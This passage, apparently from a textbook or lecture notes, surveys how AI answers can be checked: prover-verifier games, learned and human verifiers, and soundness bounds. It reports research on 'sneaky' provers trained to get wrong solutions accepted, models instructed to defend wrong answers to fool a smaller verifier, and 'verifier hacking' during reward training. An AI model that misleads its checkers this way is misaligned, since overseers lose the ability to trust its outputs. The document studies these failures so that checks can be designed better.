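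The company could instead prove that it ran the verifier on Bob's question, much as Sable proves which model produced a text. But this proof also needs a verifier, and Bob gains nothing if the company runs that one too and shows him only the verdict.

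## Verifiers that are learned or human

Suppose Bob asks a model whether his essay answers the exam question. Nobody can write a program that provably rejects every wrong answer, because nobody can define exactly which answers are right. The verifier can still be a person, or a learned verifier, which is a model trained on examples of good and bad judgements.

Either way, Bob no longer has a bound that holds for every input and every prover. Testing can give him at most *average-case soundness*, a bound on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers to a particular mix of questions from a particular collection of provers. Like an accuracy figure, this bound depends on which questions people ask, but it also depends on which models answer them.

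Suppose a learned verifier accepts 2% of the wrong answers in a test. It may accept each wrong answer with 2% probability, or it may accept all those written in one style, used in 2% of them, and reject the rest. In the second case, the same verifier would accept every wrong answer from a new model that always writes in that style.

### Training a verifier against a prover

Developers can make the test harder by training the verifier against a prover that tries to fool it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied this for yes-or-no questions. The verifier's goal is to give the right answer, and the prover's goal is to make the verifier say "yes", whether or not that is right. They therefore cooperate when the right answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

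In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. Nobody had programmed this method. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

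The researchers asked when the *equilibria* of such games are complete and sound. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, and a side that commits first takes the other's response into account. The answer depends on who commits first and on whether the verifier sees the question before it commits:

| Order of play | Is every complete and sound method an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
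|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits first, before seeing the question | Yes | Yes |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | Yes | No |
| The prover commits first, then the verifier, before seeing the question | No | No |
| The verifier sees the question before it commits | No | No |

If the verifier commits first, the prover can look for weaknesses in its strategy and exploit them. A verifier with a weakness therefore does worse than one that commits to a sound and complete check, because the prover's best response to such a check is to send valid proofs. So a strategy with a weakness cannot be an equilibrium. The definition of soundness follows the same order, fixing V and s before the choice of prover.

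If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to its messages. Any message that depends on the right answer helps the verifier recognise the "no" cases, so the prover does best by sending nothing informative. If both commit at once, they may get stuck with a prover that sends useless messages and a verifier that ignores them, because neither gains by changing alone. If the verifier sees the question before committing, it can just give the right answer to that question without learning to check anything.

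The result for verifiers that move first assumes that a complete and sound strategy exists among those the verifier could learn, and that training finds an exact equilibrium. *Neural Interactive Proofs* also links equilibria to valid proof systems, but notes that these equilibria are hard to reach because they depend on worst-case losses. Ordinary training instead reduces the average loss over sampled questions. If a prover can fool the verifier on one question in a million, the error adds almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to correct it.

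### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to language models that solve school mathematics problems. They trained one large model to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. They then used the known answers to retrain the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and repeated the process over several rounds.

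The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. In later rounds, people who had limited time to judge the solutions became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky prover's, whose mistakes had become subtler. The method can therefore produce clear explanations, but also a model that is better at misleading people. Someone who reads a single solution can't tell from the text which kind of model wrote it.

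Kirchner and colleagues limit their definition of soundness to provers from the same family as the helpful one. They prove a theorem like the earlier one for verifiers that move first. The theorem assumes that a prover can use any fixed rule for turning questions into solutions, and they point out that real language models can't. In their experiments, they measure only how well the verifiers resist a limited set of attacks.

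The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a gap that the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy instead of 80%). They tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer. A translator must then rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer, argues for a wrong one.

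Kim and Lee proved that, if the verifier moves first, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps every answer and the verifier is complete and sound. They tested the method with small models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

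The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee mention that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Since the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, 43% of the solutions still supported a wrong answer. Users would depend on the learned verifier to reject those.

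### The cost of never accepting a mistake

A learned verifier might be perfectly sound if it rejected every solution it was unsure about, but some of those solutions could be correct. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) worked out how many correct solutions it might have to reject.

They assume that a finite set H of candidate verifiers contains one that is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner sees solutions one at a time, each consisting of several steps, and must identify the first faulty step, if there is one. An expert then reveals the correct verdict, and the learner discards every candidate that disagrees. The learner makes a *soundness mistake* if it accepts a faulty step and a *completeness mistake* if it rejects a correct one.

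If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of those candidates are ruled out. With 1,024 candidates, only one is left after ten mistakes, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. In general, the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where H is the initial set of candidates.

A learner that must never accept a faulty step can accept a step only if all the remaining candidates do, not just a majority, because a single candidate that rejects it might be right. Each time the learner wrongly rejects a step, it may rule out only one candidate, so it can make up to |H| − 1 mistakes.

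Balcan and colleagues proved that this can happen. Suppose a problem has 1,024 possible solutions, only one of them faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects exactly one solution, a different one for each candidate. Whichever solution the learner is shown, one candidate rejects it, so the learner has to reject it too. If the solution was correct, the expert says so and the learner discards only that candidate. An opponent can show the learner all 1,023 correct solutions in turn, and it will reject every one.

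In the same example, a learner that follows the majority accepts every solution and is wrong only once, when it sees the faulty one. A single soundness mistake would therefore save 1,023 completeness mistakes. The saving is smaller for other sets of candidates, but Balcan and colleagues also give a limit that holds for any set. For 1,024 candidates, it comes to:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds that the best learner can be forced to make |
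|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

Some sets of candidates are much easier to learn. Consider a puzzle in which a farmer has to take several items across a river, and the learner doesn't know which of ten possible moves the rules allow. There are again 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of rules. A cautious learner accepts only solutions made up of moves it knows are allowed. Each time it wrongly rejects a solution, it learns a new allowed move, so it makes at most ten mistakes and never accepts a forbidden move. The number of mistakes therefore depends on how much the learner can find out from each one, as well as on how many candidates there are.

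These limits hold for any sequence of solutions, even one that a dishonest prover has chosen, and in that way they are stronger than an error rate from a test. But they require that the right verifier is among the candidates and that an expert reveals the right answer each time. They also limit only the total number of mistakes, so if one soundness mistake is allowed, it may be on Bob's question.

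The paper's title refers to what such a verifier can do for a weak model. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step solution without a mistake about once in a million attempts. If a good verifier checks each step and lets the model try again after a rejection, the model will almost always finish. The expert is needed only during training. The researchers bound how often the trained system gives a wrong solution to problems from a fixed distribution, and this bound is zero if the learner was perfectly sound.

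They also found a problem with training a verifier only on records of a perfect verifier's decisions. A learned verifier will sometimes reject a correct step, and the model may then produce a step it would never otherwise have produced. The records contain no such cases, because the perfect verifier never makes that mistake. In an example they constructed, a verifier trained on records must either reject many correct steps or accept faulty ones far more often than a verifier trained on the consequences of its own decisions.

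### How reliably models judge answers

Developers can also use an existing language model as the verifier without special training. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model answer multiple-choice questions and defend its answers to another. The prover gives an answer and three to five supporting claims. The verifier can accept, reject, or challenge the claim that seems weakest. After a challenge, the prover has to justify that claim and may change its answer. If the verifier has not decided after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

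The researchers treat an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. They then compare the accuracy of these answers with that of all the others. If the verifier's decisions were unrelated to the truth, the two accuracies would be equal.

They used 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, which are difficult even for people who can search the web, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the same three researchers recalculated the results and added how often the verifier accepted a wrong first answer:

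| Test | Prover and verifier | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the others | Gap (percentage points) | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | +42.4 | 7 of 47 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | +34.8 | 2 of 45 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | +6.6 | 3 of 8 |
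| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 | 134 of 417 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | +27.9 | 110 of 298 |

(For the first pair, the original paper gives a smaller gap of 32 points. The other gaps in the table are the same in both papers.)

Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts were very informative on GPQA Diamond. But on Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the answers it accepted were more likely to be right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the model challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all.

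A large gap doesn't make the accepted answers reliable either. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 28 points, yet 41% of the accepted answers were wrong. Their verifier accepted wrong first answers slightly more often than the weaker verifier did (37%). The gap was still large because their verifier also accepted 73% of the right ones.

Calculating the gap requires an answer key, as the later paper points out, although Sedoc and colleagues describe its collapse as a warning sign that requires none. Someone who used the Claude pair on hard questions without known answers would see a mix of acceptances and rejections, much as on easier questions. The verifier accepted about 31% of answers on Humanity's Last Exam and 55% on GPQA Diamond, but a careful verifier would also accept fewer answers on a harder test.

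A simpler method did about as well as the dialogue on GPQA Diamond. Sedoc and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question eight times and accepted only unanimous answers. The answers were unanimous on 72% of questions, and 91.5% of those were right. When the dialogue required the verifier to make at least one challenge, 65% of answers passed, and 89.9% of those were right. The two methods tend to miss different mistakes. On the 107 questions where both methods accepted the answer, it was right 96.3% of the time.

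All these provers were trying to give the right answer. In the later paper, the researchers also told Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. This rose to 18 cases (9%) when the prover also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was told to keep up a convincing defence, although the difference could be due to chance. We can't use 9% as a soundness error, because the researchers tried only two sets of instructions, and a prover trained to fool this verifier might succeed far more often.

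### Rewarding a model for acceptance

Training by verifier reward produces this sort of prover because it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues proposed the method for sound verifiers, but Paradise says in his lecture that in practice verifiers "have rarely been provably sound".

Under future research, he lists a hopeful and a pessimistic possibility for training with average-case soundness. It may turn out to be a "useful and meaningful notion", or it may lead to "verifier hacking", meaning that the model learns to get wrong answers accepted. (A third, "pragmatic" entry is to write a position paper.)

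A simple argument supports the hopeful view. Let e be the probability that the model's answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it. The reasoning that gave α ≥ β − s for a sound verifier also gives α ≥ β − e. So if the verifier accepts 90% of answers and e is 1%, at least 89% of the model's answers are right. This bound needs no guarantee about every input or every prover. Experience also supports using imperfect verifiers in training. Paradise mentions Tülu 3, a 2024 language model whose developers used this kind of reward and got better results on mathematics and following instructions than with an earlier method.

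But e is specific to one model, and training changes the model. In the earlier example, the model is right only once in 1,000 questions, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts about ten wrong answers for each right one, and training reinforces every accepted answer. If the model eventually produced only answers like the accepted ones, in the same proportions, the verifier would accept everything and 91% of the answers would be wrong.

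At that point e is 91%, and the formula correctly gives 9% as the minimum share of right answers. Anyone who still used the old value of 1% would conclude that at least 99% were right. A soundness error of 1% couldn't go out of date like this, because training doesn't change s.

Models learn to exploit flawed checkers during training. Developers who rely on average-case soundness therefore have to keep measuring e on the current model's answers, using an independent source of right answers. Even an up-to-date e gives Bob only another average over questions.

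### People as verifiers

Zhang and Sedoc (2025), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, showed that a conversation in which a person questions a model can count as an interactive proof if the person is an "Effective Verifier". Such a person can recognise valid responses and find errors before getting too tired to continue. The result also assumes that the rounds are independent of one another.

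*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces this idealised person with one who makes mistakes. For each check, the theory needs three numbers:

- q is the largest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the smallest probability that the person carries it out correctly.
- a is the smallest probability that an honest model gives an adequate response.

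A false claim is certain to fail only if the check exposes the error and the person makes no slip, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes one check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q),

and it passes n checks with probability at most this number to the power n. A true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. As with repeated runs of an interactive proof, extra checks make it harder for both false and true claims to pass.

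For example, suppose a model claims that a large table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B. A person checking this claim could redo the whole multiplication, which would expose any error if they did it perfectly. Or they could use Freivalds' check, in which they multiply a random column of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. This takes much less work, and a wrong product passes at most half the time.

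The researchers compare the two methods under the assumption that the person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time and each short check about 99.1% of the time. They aim to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time:

| Method | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
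| Five short checks | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

Only the short checks are guaranteed to meet both targets, but the full multiplication would also meet them if it were somewhat easier for the person. The advantage of the short checks therefore depends on assumptions about human reliability.

Other tasks don't divide up so well. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The organiser checks requirements at random and gets each check right 90% of the time. If just one requirement fails, a random check has only a 0.9% chance of exposing it. The schedule would have to pass more than 300 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one down to 5%, which is more work than checking all 100 requirements once. If every mistake on a met requirement made her reject it, even a perfect schedule would almost never pass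 300 checks.

When q and c are known, the bound on false claims holds for every prover, however dishonest, so it is a soundness guarantee rather than an average. The structure of the task often provides q, as in Freivalds' check, but c is harder to establish because it has to hold at every point in the conversation, even if the model's responses are accurate but deliberately confusing. Knowing that people do such checks correctly 99% of the time on average is therefore not enough. Nobody has yet measured c for real reviewers, and Kirchner and colleagues found that people made more mistakes as a model learned to mislead them.

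### Proofs that use a few human answers

People can also contribute judgements without doing the verification. Suppose a company wants to know whether a contract of 10,000 passages is clearly written. A lawyer could judge any one passage, but judging them all would take too long.

*Debate* is an earlier proposal for such cases. Two AI models argue for opposite conclusions, and a person or a weaker program decides which is right. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi object that this requires two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They looked for proofs that need only one untrusted prover.

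Chen and colleagues treat the task as a calculation that uses human answers to many questions, and they want the verifier to ask only a few of these questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that this is impossible in general. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the calculation is *robust*, meaning the result stays the same if a small share ε of the answers changes.

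Suppose the contract passes if at least 90% of its passages are clear, and the true share is well above or below 90%. The prover reports what the lawyer would say about each passage. The verifier can then ask the lawyer about 300 random passages, which will reveal a false report about 95% of the time if more than 1% of the reports are false. If fewer are false, the result doesn't change. An interactive proof then shows that the prover calculated the result correctly from the reported answers.

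Verification becomes harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could adjust its reports along the way. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send short checksums of all its questions and answers at the start. Their proofs are doubly efficient. In one version, the number of human answers required is roughly proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many the whole calculation uses. However, this version is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

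They also consider answers that follow a simple algebraic formula (a polynomial of low degree), in which case the verifier needs only one of them. This could be useful for a database, which anyone can convert into that form, but there is no reason to expect a lawyer's opinions to follow such a formula.

In all these results, the human answers define what is correct. If the lawyer misunderstands a type of clause, a fully sound proof still establishes the wrong result. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and that rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people can often achieve it. These methods help with occasional slips, but not with a mistake most lawyers would make.

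Requiring robustness also excludes some of the most important questions. Chen and colleagues open with the example of a contract in which every passage has to be correct. One harmful passage among 10,000 would change the result, so it isn't robust to a 1% change in the answers. Asking several lawyers about each passage doesn't solve this. A prover could hide the harmful passage by misreporting only half of the answers about it, which is one in 20,000 of all the answers. To detect such a small share of false reports, the verifier would need roughly 20,000 human answers, twice as many as there are passages in the contract.
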